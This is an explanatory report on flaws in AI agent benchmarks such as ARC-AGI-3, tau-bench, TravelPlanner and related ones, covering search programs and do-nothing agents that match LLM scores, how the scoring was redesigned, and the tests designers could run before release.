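Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, note that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, which made them vulnerable to a search through possible programs. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 possible two-step programs, but 10 billion five-step ones. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, therefore uses puzzles with more steps. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed both the games and how it scores them.

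### The redesigned games

The full benchmark, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The other 110 are private, and ARC Prize designed them to be harder than the public games and different from them.

Before accepting a game, the developers tested how often random play could win. A game failed one test if random play completed any level after the first within a million actions. For another test, a program mapped a level much as the graph explorer does, with a node for each state and a link for each action, and used the map to estimate how often random play would win. The threshold was one win in 10,000 attempts. The developers accepted an occasional lucky win on the first level of each game, which is a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of ls20, for example, once in 355 attempts.

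The developers also required several kinds of rules in each game, so that later levels wouldn't just be larger versions of earlier ones. To check that two games differed enough, they tested whether a single program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. At least two of ten human testers had to complete every level of a game on their first try.

These checks target random play, but systematic search is more efficient. With equal limits on the preview games, the graph explorer completed 19 levels and random play completed 9. A program that keeps records could still complete a level that random play almost never does, so the scoring has to guard against systematic search.

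### A score that penalises extra actions

In the preview, an agent that took ten times as many actions as a person got a tenth of the credit for the level. The 2026 score squares that ratio:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 now gets 1% of the credit. The foundation sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by testers who completed the level. An agent that takes fewer actions than the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

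The table shows what four imaginary agents would score on such a game under each rule.

| Agent | Preview rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all five levels as efficiently as the human baseline | 100% | 100% |
| Completes all five with 10 times as many actions | 10% | 1% |
| Completes all five with 100 times as many actions | 1% | 0.01% |
| Completes only the first two, as efficiently as the baseline | 40% | 20% |

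Even StochasticGoose would have scored almost nothing under the new rule. In the preview, it averaged about 14,000 actions per completed level, including actions on levels it never finished. One of the longer preview levels takes a person about 50 actions, and if the program took 14,000, it would get roughly 0.001% of the credit for that level.

When the foundation tests frontier models, it also stops them once they have taken five times as many actions as the median person. A search program under that limit would rarely finish a difficult level.

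ARC Prize justifies the penalty for extra actions by defining intelligence as efficiency, and notes that outside games an action can take time or cause damage. But a search program that completes the games can still score low under this rule if it needs too many actions. Where failed attempts have no consequences, such as in a simulator, a program that takes many actions but always finishes might be adequate.

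StochasticGoose's 12.58% is not comparable with any score from 2026, because the games and the scoring formula both changed. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) nevertheless compares it with the 0.30 it reports for a competition entry based on breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. The paper concludes that 0.30 exceeds 12.58%. Other entries to the same contest report scores such as 75.56, so the 0.30 is probably a percentage too, which would mean that exhaustive search had almost stopped working.

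### From below 1% to 100%

The LLMs did no better at launch. The best of the four frontier models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. All four played with only a short prompt telling them they were playing a game and should try to win.

With more support, LLMs could already complete some of the games. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. With it, a model completed all three public preview games in about as many actions as people take, whereas the graph explorer never got past the third level of ft09. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. In its report, the foundation takes this as evidence that researchers had fitted their harnesses to the games they knew.

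Scores rose quickly from July. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2% on 24 July. Part of the difficulty had been memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With this setting, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

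ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives that model's score under each harness, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures for newer models.

| Model (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
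|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but the gap from 81.2% suggests it was the Provider Adapter. The best models now score too closely to tell apart with that harness, though they still differ by about 30 points with the other.

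GPT-6 Astra reached these scores while using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The best run cost about $19,000, or $340 per game. Because the test games are private, the model can't have memorised their solutions, but companies may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation warns in its report that such training can raise scores without improving performance on anything else.

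### LLMs also win on limited hardware

LLMs now lead on ARC-AGI-3 by a wide margin, even when companies can't spend thousands of dollars on a test. The foundation's 2026 competition is on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access. These limits rule out the largest commercial models and should suit a search program that needs little compute.

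The first milestone prize was for the best open-source entries up to 30 June, and all three winners used LLMs. First place went to The Duck, which runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to ARC Prize. It loads the game state into Python, writes code to examine it, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. When the history grows too long, it deletes the oldest messages. Its developers, Tufa Labs, had won a year earlier with StochasticGoose, which used no language model. They found that hand-made tools reduced the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised.

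The second-placed entry, Reki, uses some ideas similar to those in the earlier graph explorer and StochasticGoose. It gets its next few actions from a 31-billion-parameter model, but when it needs a fallback or exploratory click, fixed rules favour small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. It also stops clicking on kinds of object that never respond.

Tufa Labs later won the full competition in December with 72.56%, Faisal reports. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its LLM agents test guesses about a game with short sequences of actions, then save the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files.

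Search is still useful in such systems because the score counts only actions in the game itself. An agent that has worked out the rules can write them as a program and try thousands of moves there without affecting its score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that does this. An LLM writes a program that predicts what each action will do, tests it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With two Claude models, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. That score overstates Schema's performance, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The search programs of 2025 had no such model of the rules, so they had to try every move in the game itself.

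## τ-bench: an agent that does nothing and still scores

A program that takes no action passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench ("tau-bench"), slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024 to test whether an agent can talk to a customer, follow a company's rules and make the right changes to its records. The do-nothing program can't do any of this. It passes because the correct response to many requests is to refuse them, which leaves the database unchanged.

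### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, GPT-4 plays a customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has only the customer's messages, the company's policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the database. The airline's database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

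In one airline task, Mia Li wants to change her flight's destination from Los Angeles to San Francisco. She has a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow agents to change, but she booked it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it. The agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as the baggage allowance for each class of ticket.

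Two conversations can differ in every sentence and both be correct, so the scoring program ignores most of what the agent writes. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would produce. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required text:

reward = database matches (1 or 0) × required text present (1 or 0)

In one of the shop's tasks, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages.

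Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks without behaving correctly, for instance by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. They also worked to give every task exactly one correct final database. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4-Turbo and checked all those with low success rates. This is a good way to find ambiguous or impossible tasks, but it wouldn't reveal a task that is too easy to pass.

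### Passing without a reply

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent would look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The task also has no required text. An agent that stops immediately therefore scores 1 for the database and 1 for the text, and its reward is 1 × 1 = 1, even though it never answered the customer.

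The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and about seven of the 115 shop tasks (6%). The airline has more complicated rules on changes and cancellations, which probably led the designers to write more requests that an agent should refuse. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has a milder version of this fault. Some of its questions have no answer, and the LLM that grades them accepts an empty reply, so a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the benchmark.

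### Better than GPT-4o?

In Yao and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, three points below the do-nothing agent. With only 50 tasks, that is a difference of one or two tasks. Daniel Kang, one of Zhu's co-authors, reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that the do-nothing agent also beats o3-mini, a later reasoning model from OpenAI. The leaderboard published with the *τ-bench* code lists GPT-4o at 42.0% and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46.0%, both above the do-nothing agent.

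These agents fall behind on the measure of reliability that Yao and colleagues introduced, called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent passes the same task k times out of k. If an agent runs a task n times and passes c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. The benchmark averages the result over all tasks. An agent that passes a task in three of four runs gets 75% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2 and zero for k = 4. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way in every run, so its score does not fall as k increases.

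| Agent (airline tasks) | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

From two runs upwards, doing nothing beats every LLM agent on that leaderboard.

None of the 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passes has any required text, so unless an LLM agent crashes, it can fail one of them only by changing the database when it shouldn't. In those cases, the airline would have been better off if the agent had never replied. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, found that mistakes in actions that change the database are especially harmful, with each additional one reducing the odds of success on the airline tasks by up to 92%. At that rate, one such mistake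 would lower an agent's chance of success from 50% to about 7%.

A single pass rate doesn't distinguish correct refusals from success on other tasks. An agent that handled 15 of the 19 refusals correctly but only 3 of the other 31 tasks would score 36%, as would one that handled 4 refusals and 14 of the other tasks. The second would be far more useful to customers with legitimate requests, but also far more likely to grant improper ones. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the do-nothing agent scores 100% on the refusals and zero on everything else.

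### The checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience of building benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that won academic awards. Ten of its 43 items concern task validity, 20 concern outcome validity, and 13 concern what a benchmark's developers should report. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. They applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build, and their corrections removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

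Four items deal with guessable answers and trivial agents, meaning agents that do nothing, act at random or follow a fixed script:

- If the scorer searches the agent's messages for an answer, the answer should be too complex to guess.
- If the scorer compares the final state of a database or website with the correct one, a trivial change shouldn't be enough to produce the correct state.
- If the scorer compares a final answer with the correct one, random guessing should have little chance of success.
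- The developers should report how trivial agents score.

τ-bench failed the items on searching messages and comparing states because some of its tasks have no required text and no required change. It also had no trivial baseline. This was normal, since only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had one. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, whose developers reported how well a search engine did. Six of the ten reported human results, which take much more work to collect.

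A do-nothing baseline takes almost no effort to run, and it is useful even when it scores zero. Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing scores 0% on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, which shows that an agent has to do something to get any credit. More active baselines, such as the random play that ARC Prize used to screen its games, can catch tasks that an agent could complete by luck.

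### Which kind of validity failed?

A benchmark has task validity if success depends on the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the score reflects success. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing any of the airline's rules. But in their item-by-item assessment, they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct points for the same fault under outcome validity.

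Whether this is a failure of task validity or outcome validity depends on what counts as completing the task. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the do-nothing agent completes it without having the ability being tested, so task validity fails. If the task is to serve the customer according to the policy, the agent hasn't completed it and the scorer wrongly passes it, so outcome validity fails. The second definition is closer to what Yao and colleagues set out to test, which includes talking to the customer and following the rules.

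TravelPlanner's problem is easier to classify because the solver's passing plans are real successes, so only task validity is in doubt. Better scoring could fix τ-bench's fault, for example by requiring the agent to explain why it refused, as TREK does for its impossible trips. Stricter checks on TravelPlanner would improve the plans, but a programmer could add the new conditions to the solver.

Running a trivial baseline on TravelPlanner would also not have revealed that its tasks suited a solver, which someone could only discover by running one. An agent that does nothing delivers no plan and scores zero, the same final score as the greedy search.

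Neither the do-nothing agent nor the solver cheats. Shao and colleagues point out that a faulty scoring rule can produce a misleading score even if the agent is not trying to exploit it.

### What later versions changed

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, a month before Zhu and colleagues published their result, and now directs users of the original benchmark to it. The new version includes fixes to the code and adds telecom tasks, described in *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which the customer has tools too. The agent may have to guide the customer through the steps needed to fix a problem. A program generates these tasks from smaller parts and can check the results. Doing nothing would presumably fail most of them, since the customer's problem would remain.

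A third version, τ³-bench, followed on 18 March 2026, according to Barres. It adds voice conversations and a set of banking tasks in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The banking tasks require changes such as freezing a card or opening a dispute, so an agent that does nothing should score poorly on them. At launch, the best LLM, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of them.

The new version also corrects more than 75 of the existing tasks. In its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, Sierra credits outside contributors, especially Amazon for its audit, and describes fixes to wrong answers, ambiguous instructions and loose scoring criteria. The announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing result. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. Such faults can make a good agent fail,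 which is the opposite problem from passing an agent that does nothing.

Correcting individual tasks doesn't necessarily change how the benchmark scores a refusal. EvalScope's *τ³-bench*, the documentation for a tool that runs the new version, includes a sample airline task in which Emma Kim wants to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but she argues that someone told her she didn't need insurance. The scoring criteria list no required actions or information. They include a statement that the agent should refuse, but the reward depends only on the database and the required information. An agent that answered every message with "Sorry, I can't help with that" would meet these criteria without reading the policy. So would an agent that returned nothing, unless the software rejects empty replies.

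A separate version of the benchmark's code, maintained by a UK government project, comes closer to fixing the problem. Its airline scoring also uses an LLM to judge whether the agent met goals written in ordinary language, according to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*. GPT-5 scored 58.0% with this version and 62.5% on the official leaderboard, but the gap could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the lower score is about seven points. An LLM judge isn't a complete safeguard, since WebArena's judge accepted empty replies.

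The best LLM agents now score well above the do-nothing agent. The highest accuracy in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers only the 26 airline tasks without known faults, is 83.1%. Another agent on the list scores 32.1%. Without a do-nothing score for those 26 tasks, a reader can't tell whether that agent is better than one that never replies.

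## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares five benchmarks on which a solver, a search program or an agent that does nothing has matched or beaten LLM agents.

| Benchmark | What did the solving | What made the task easy for it | What was left to the LLM | How the designers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | An SMT solver | Thirteen published rules and a database listing every option | Reading requests that GPT-4 had written from a short form | Leaderboard rules against structured queries and hand-written hints |
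| ChinaTravel | A search program for travel, with partial success | A full database and 25 fixed feasibility rules | Translating open-ended requests and ranking places for the search | ChinaTravel was itself a response to the TravelPlanner result |
| PlanBench (Blocksworld) | A classical planner | A complete formal description and very few possible states | Nothing | They had built the test around a planner; they later tried longer problems |
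| ARC-AGI-3 preview | Programs that tried actions and recorded the results | Deterministic games in which extra actions cost little | Nothing | New games, screening against random play, and a heavier penalty for extra actions |
| τ-bench (airline) | An agent that does nothing | Requests that the airline should refuse, which leave the database unchanged | Nothing | Corrected tasks and new domains, with no mention of the do-nothing result |

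τ-bench differs from the rest because a better scoring rule would fail its do-nothing agent. On the other four, the programs produced trips within budget, correctly stacked blocks and completed levels, so no correction to the scoring would turn those results into failures. ARC Prize could lower the search programs' scores only by changing what it rewarded.

The programs' lead has also lasted longer on some benchmarks than on others. LLMs overtook search on ARC-AGI-3 within a year and have roughly caught up with general-purpose planners on Blocksworld. On TravelPlanner, no published result shows an LLM scoring close to 90% without a solver or checker, though perhaps only because nobody has published a test of the strongest models of late 2026.

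### Signs that the constraints were too easy

A designer could have spotted most of TravelPlanner's weaknesses without running a solver. Its requests were easy to interpret because they came from templates and drew on a short, closed list of constraint types. In *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues asked two LLMs to list the constraints in these requests without planning anything. GPT-4o got 99.89% right and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got 99.78%. Both failed on a request for rooms that were "neither shared nor subject to visitor restrictions" and also private, which states one condition twice. Since LLMs can interpret the requests almost perfectly, nearly all the remaining difficulty lies in finding a plan, which a solver can do.

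A solver also needs every option in a structured form and an exact definition of a valid plan. TravelPlanner has both, and so does TREK, whose published scoring rules a programmer could copy into a script. Publishing the rules is reasonable, since secret rules would be unfair to every entrant. But it is a warning sign when a program can satisfy every rule and still produce a plan that no traveller would want. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that solver-based systems often produced plans that were "technically valid yet practically implausible".

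The number of options also matters because it affects how long a search takes. ChinaTravel also has complete data and published rules, but its much larger number of places was enough to stop To the Globe (TTG), Meta's MILP system.

The last sign that a benchmark may be solvable without an LLM is a weak or missing non-LLM baseline. TravelPlanner's only non-LLM baseline was a greedy search that ignored most of the rules, and its score of zero made the tasks look harder than they were. Many newer benchmarks still report no non-LLM baseline. This sign was the most useful one for ARC-AGI-3 and τ-bench, because neither has a list of constraints to inspect.

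### Tests to run before release

Four inexpensive tests would have exposed these problems before publication:

1. Run trivial agents, including one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that refuses every request.
2. Run a search program with the same budget of actions as the LLM agents.
3. Run a solver with oracle translation, so that it receives the correct formal constraints instead of an LLM's version.
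4. Measure separately how often an LLM translates the requests correctly.

The always-refuse agent is worth testing alongside the do-nothing agent because many newer benchmarks include impossible requests. One example is TravelBench, a set of 1,100 real queries from users of Alibaba's map service, described in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An agent can answer 500 of the queries directly, must question the user to answer another 500, and can't answer the remaining 100 with the tools provided. On those 100, it passes if its first response contains a fixed tag meaning "unsolved". The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the three parts, so an agent that always produced the tag would get 100% on the impossible queries and at least 33.3 overall. This figure is calculated from the scoring formula, as the paper reports no test of a trivial agent.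 The weakest of the 15 LLMs tested scored 53.0. TREK avoids the problem by mixing possible and impossible trips and penalising wrong refusals.

Methods need to be compared under the same limit because search can nearly always raise its score with more attempts. On the ARC-AGI-3 preview games, the graph explorer still beat an LLM agent when both had 4,000 actions, which is stronger evidence against the games than its score from an unlimited run. The right unit for the limit depends on the task. Zhang, Mao and colleagues, whose system translates Blocksworld and similar problems for a planner, limited each method to six candidates that the solver could check. With the same small model and limit, a method that revised its translations using the solver's error messages solved 49.8% of problems and their trained version solved 70.8%, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

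Oracle translation shows how much of the task a solver could do if reading were no obstacle. A pass rate near 100% would mean that the benchmark can test an LLM's reading but can't show that the planning needs an LLM. A low rate is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the problems are hard or only that the designers chose a poor solver, as TTG's failure on ChinaTravel illustrates, so designers should try more than one kind of solver.

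Translation accuracy needs its own measure because a wrong translation can still lead to a passing plan. If the LLM leaves out a request for a non-smoking hotel, the solver may pick one by chance. ChinaTravel compares the syntax of the LLM's translation with that of a reference translation. A designer could instead test a large pool of plans against both translations and check whether they accept the same ones. Zhang, Mao and colleagues use a related measure called drift, the share of the solver's successes that don't match the meaning of the original problem.

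### Splitting one score in two

Suppose a benchmark has 200 requests to timetable conference talks. An LLM translates each request for a solver, which makes the timetable. The complete system passes 126 requests, or 63%, but that score doesn't show at which step the other 74 failed.

The designers then run two of the tests above. People check the LLM's translations and find that 140 are correct. With oracle translation, the solver finds a valid timetable for 160 requests and runs out of time on the other 40. Comparing the two results request by request gives this table:

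| | Solver succeeds with correct constraints | Solver runs out of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's translation is correct | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| LLM's translation is wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The system passes the 120 requests in the top left and six of the 40 below them, for a total of 126. In those six, the timetable happened to meet a condition that the LLM had missed. Of the 74 failures, 34 came from reading errors alone, 20 from solving errors alone and 20 from both.

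Perfect translation would raise the score from 63% to 80%, and a perfect solver working from the LLM's translations would raise it to 73%. Those gains of 17 and 10 points make up 27 of the 37 points between the current score and 100%. The other 10 points come from 20 requests that would pass only if both the translation and the solver improved.

A designer who ran only the oracle test might conclude from the 17-point gain that misreading affects 17% of requests, when the LLM misread 30% of them. The small gain from oracle translation in *ChinaTravel* probably understates misreading in the same way.

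The same method works for an LLM that plans by itself. Zhang, Ye and colleagues gave two models a list of lodgings and asked them to pick all those that met a TravelPlanner request's room type and house rules, ignoring price and minimum stay. GPT-4o chose exactly the right set 9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 10%. The models could state the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to apply them. When the researchers supplied the correct constraints, the rates rose only to 18% and 24%. An exact match is a strict standard for a long list, but a one-line database filter would meet it every time.

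### Does solver success cost a benchmark its value?

A solver's success matters if the benchmark is supposed to show that a task needs an LLM agent. TravelPlanner can't support that claim, because a solver did the planning. The low scores of LLM agents also aren't evidence that automated travel planning is still far off, at least for trips of this kind. The best LLM agent on the leaderboard is a poor choice for a company if a solver with an LLM front end produces passing plans for twice as many requests.

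Cheng and colleagues write that TravelPlanner was "soon solved" because its tasks and constraints were relatively simple. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) goes further and describes travel planning for a single user as "approaching saturation". That is too strong if it means that scores no longer separate LLM agents, because their scores on TravelPlanner range from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model and its training.

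A solver's success need not matter if the claim is about what an LLM can do unaided. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested LLMs on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable starting positions, and none needs more than 31 moves. A textbook search program solves all of them, and the researchers used one to find the shortest solution for each puzzle. They barred the LLMs from running code because any success with it would depend partly on outside computation.

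The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30% of 50 puzzles on its first attempt. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved one puzzle with the simplest prompt and none with the others. Most of the weaker models' failures were illegal moves, which suggests that the models lost track of the board. This finding holds even though a search program solved every puzzle. The program also made the test better, because the researchers could use it to grade difficulty exactly and generate new puzzles that no model had seen.

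In a further experiment, the researchers listed the legal moves and asked the models for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves. Each request showed only the current position, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. The result may therefore reflect this format as much as the models' ability to plan when something else tracks the board.

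Real agents can run code, so how much their unaided ability matters depends on whether skill at problems with known algorithms carries over to problems without them. The evidence is mixed. Training on TravelPlanner made Wu and colleagues' small model worse at answering questions from Wikipedia. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had better results with more varied problems. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 planning tasks drawn from more than 30 types, such as grouping students and allocating materials. Its average pass rate on TravelPlanner rose from 28.9% to 46.9%, and its score on Collie, a test of following complex instructions, rose from 38.3% to 53.2%.

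The kind of problem also mattered. Zhao and colleagues prefer tasks with a single best answer or a well-specified optimum, which is also what an optimising solver needs. Training on these tasks raised the average score on three instruction-following tests by 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 points for a similar number of planning tasks with looser answers. A property that makes a task easy for a solver can therefore make it more useful for training, because the checking program gives the model a clearer signal.

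### When the agent writes the solver

LLMs and solvers are less separate than the comparison between them assumes, because an agent can now write a search program, run it and report the result. *BeyondBench* (2025) measured how much difference this makes on puzzles with known algorithms. Without tools, models solved 34.2% of Tower of Hanoi problems, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. That rose to 35.1% with a calculator, 34.4% with web search and 78.4% with the ability to run code. On Sudoku, running code added 54.9 percentage points. A score on such puzzles means little unless the benchmark states whether the agent could run code.

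The LLM still does part of the work in these cases. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that restated a mathematical problem in a form that enumeration or search could handle, then wrote the code. At other times, it used code to test a guess or do a long calculation. For TravelPlanner, Hao and colleagues did the restating themselves when they wrote sample code for nearly every kind of constraint.

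An agent can write the whole search algorithm, or it can describe the constraints and leave the search to an existing solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tests these as separate skills. In one condition, it bans solver libraries, so the LLM must design the algorithm. In two others, the LLM lists variables and constraints, and the open-source solver CP-SAT does the search. The paper's title recommends describing the constraints.

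For very large problems, designing the algorithm can work better. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code some well-known scheduling problems. In a job-shop problem, each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. One problem has 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, with 100,000 operations in total. The best published schedule finished at time 533,080, and no schedule can finish before 522,298. The agent wrote a program that found a schedule finishing at 525,515, within 0.7% of that limit.

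The same program, unchanged, improved the best known schedules for all ten problems. With equal time on the same computer, its schedules were at most 1.8% above the lower bound, while those of two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, were between 2.4% and 5.8% above it. CP Optimizer did better on another set of problems, in which robots carry jobs between machines but processing takes most of the time.

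An ordinary search program placed the 100,000 operations, but the agent chose the method and wrote the program, so the result doesn't fit neatly under either "LLM" or "solver". Hao and colleagues' LLM, by contrast, mostly adapted code that people had written. Who turned the problem into something a program could search is more informative than either label. Albrecht and colleagues report this by separating autonomous runs, in which the agent received only the task, from assisted runs, in which they also supplied goals, feedback and research papers but no solver code.

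TravelPlanner's leaderboard rules don't account for an agent that reads an unfamiliar task and writes its own Z3 program. Such an agent would break the ban on structured formats, even though it wouldn't be relying on a method tailored to one benchmark, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

An agent that can write a solver may not do so. When Qu and colleagues let Claude Code write programs for TripScore, it rarely wrote useful ones. A benchmark that allows code therefore also tests whether an agent recognises when a search program would help. Running the same agent with and without code would show how much of its score depends on this. Shao and colleagues propose a similar test for shortcuts, which compares an agent's score when it uses a shortcut with its score on the same task when it can't. Code counts as a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure unaided planning, but not if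 it is meant to measure whether the agent can get the work done.

### Stricter constraints and larger problems

Making a travel benchmark harder by adding constraints tends to hurt LLM agents more than solvers. Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the same kinds of system, or collected results for them, on subsets of three benchmarks. One benchmark, TripCraft, requires a timed schedule for each day and checks some of the gaps between activities.

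| System | TravelPlanner | TripCraft (three-day trips) | ChinaTravel (human validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch, an LLM agent from Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-Modulo | 20.6% | 0% | 3.2% |
| TTG (MILP solver) | 91.7% | 81.1% | 1.3% |
| Hao and colleagues' approach (SMT solver) | 93.3% | 93.6% | – |

TripCraft's schedules reduced LLM-Modulo's pass rate from 20.6% to zero, while the SMT system did as well as before. The systems use different LLMs, so small gaps in the table mean little, but this gap is large. WorldTravel's tightly connected bookings would probably have the same effect, since each fixed booking leaves a solver fewer options to search.

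TTG failed only on ChinaTravel, probably because the problems were too large, though a more compact formulation might have worked. Yet a program designed for the structure of job-shop scheduling came close to the best possible answer on a problem with 100,000 operations, which is far larger than any holiday-planning problem. A benchmark that is hard for solvers mainly because of its size may therefore be solved once a person or an AI agent writes a better search program.

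*CRAFT* (November 2026), by Shahd Elmahallawy and Ahmed Eldawy of the University of California, Riverside, criticizes TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel for a different reason, that neither requires a system to compute a route. The researchers instead wrote 1,600 original routing queries, plus 1,000 modelled on an existing set. In one example, a driver whose electric car has 10% of its charge left wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a Thai restaurant. The best route has to include a charging station. Standard methods for routes with limited resources don't cover this case, because they assume a resource is never replenished.

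Requiring agents to compute routes would make the travel benchmarks more realistic, but it wouldn't make them harder for solvers. In CRAFT, an LLM writes four short functions for each query. They set up the starting state, update it along each road, compare two partial routes and recognise a finished one. A version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths since the 1950s, then searches for the route. The system answered up to 93% of the main set of queries correctly, compared with at most 42% for the best alternative. As in Hao and colleagues' system, the LLM writes the formal problem and a conventional algorithm solves it, but in CRAFT the LLM has more of the problem to write.

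### Open requests and the problem of checking them

Solvers can't interpret natural language, so making requests open-ended does more to keep them from solving a benchmark than making the problems larger. But answers to open-ended requests are also harder to score. Even with ChinaTravel's formal language, people had to correct the translation of each human request into that language before a program could check a plan.

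TravelBench's designers gave up exact checking for most of their queries. They argue that rules are unreliable for conversations and for such a wide range of requests, so an LLM, Gemini-3-Flash, rates each response from 1 to 5 on three or four criteria. The score for one query is:

score = (average rating − 1) / 4 × correction × (1 − share of invalid tool calls)

The correction comes from a second LLM check, which in about 3% of cases lowers ratings that look too generous. If the average rating is 4, the second check finds no problem, and one of the agent's ten tool calls is invalid, the score is 0.75 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.675.

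Cheng and colleagues had the judge rate the same responses three times, and the overall scores hardly changed. Its ratings differed from those of people by 0.52 points on average, and people differed from one another by 0.48. This is good agreement, but an average error of half a point out of five could still matter when two agents' scores are close. The researchers also warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge, so if a newer model replaced Gemini-3-Flash, its scores could not be compared with earlier results.

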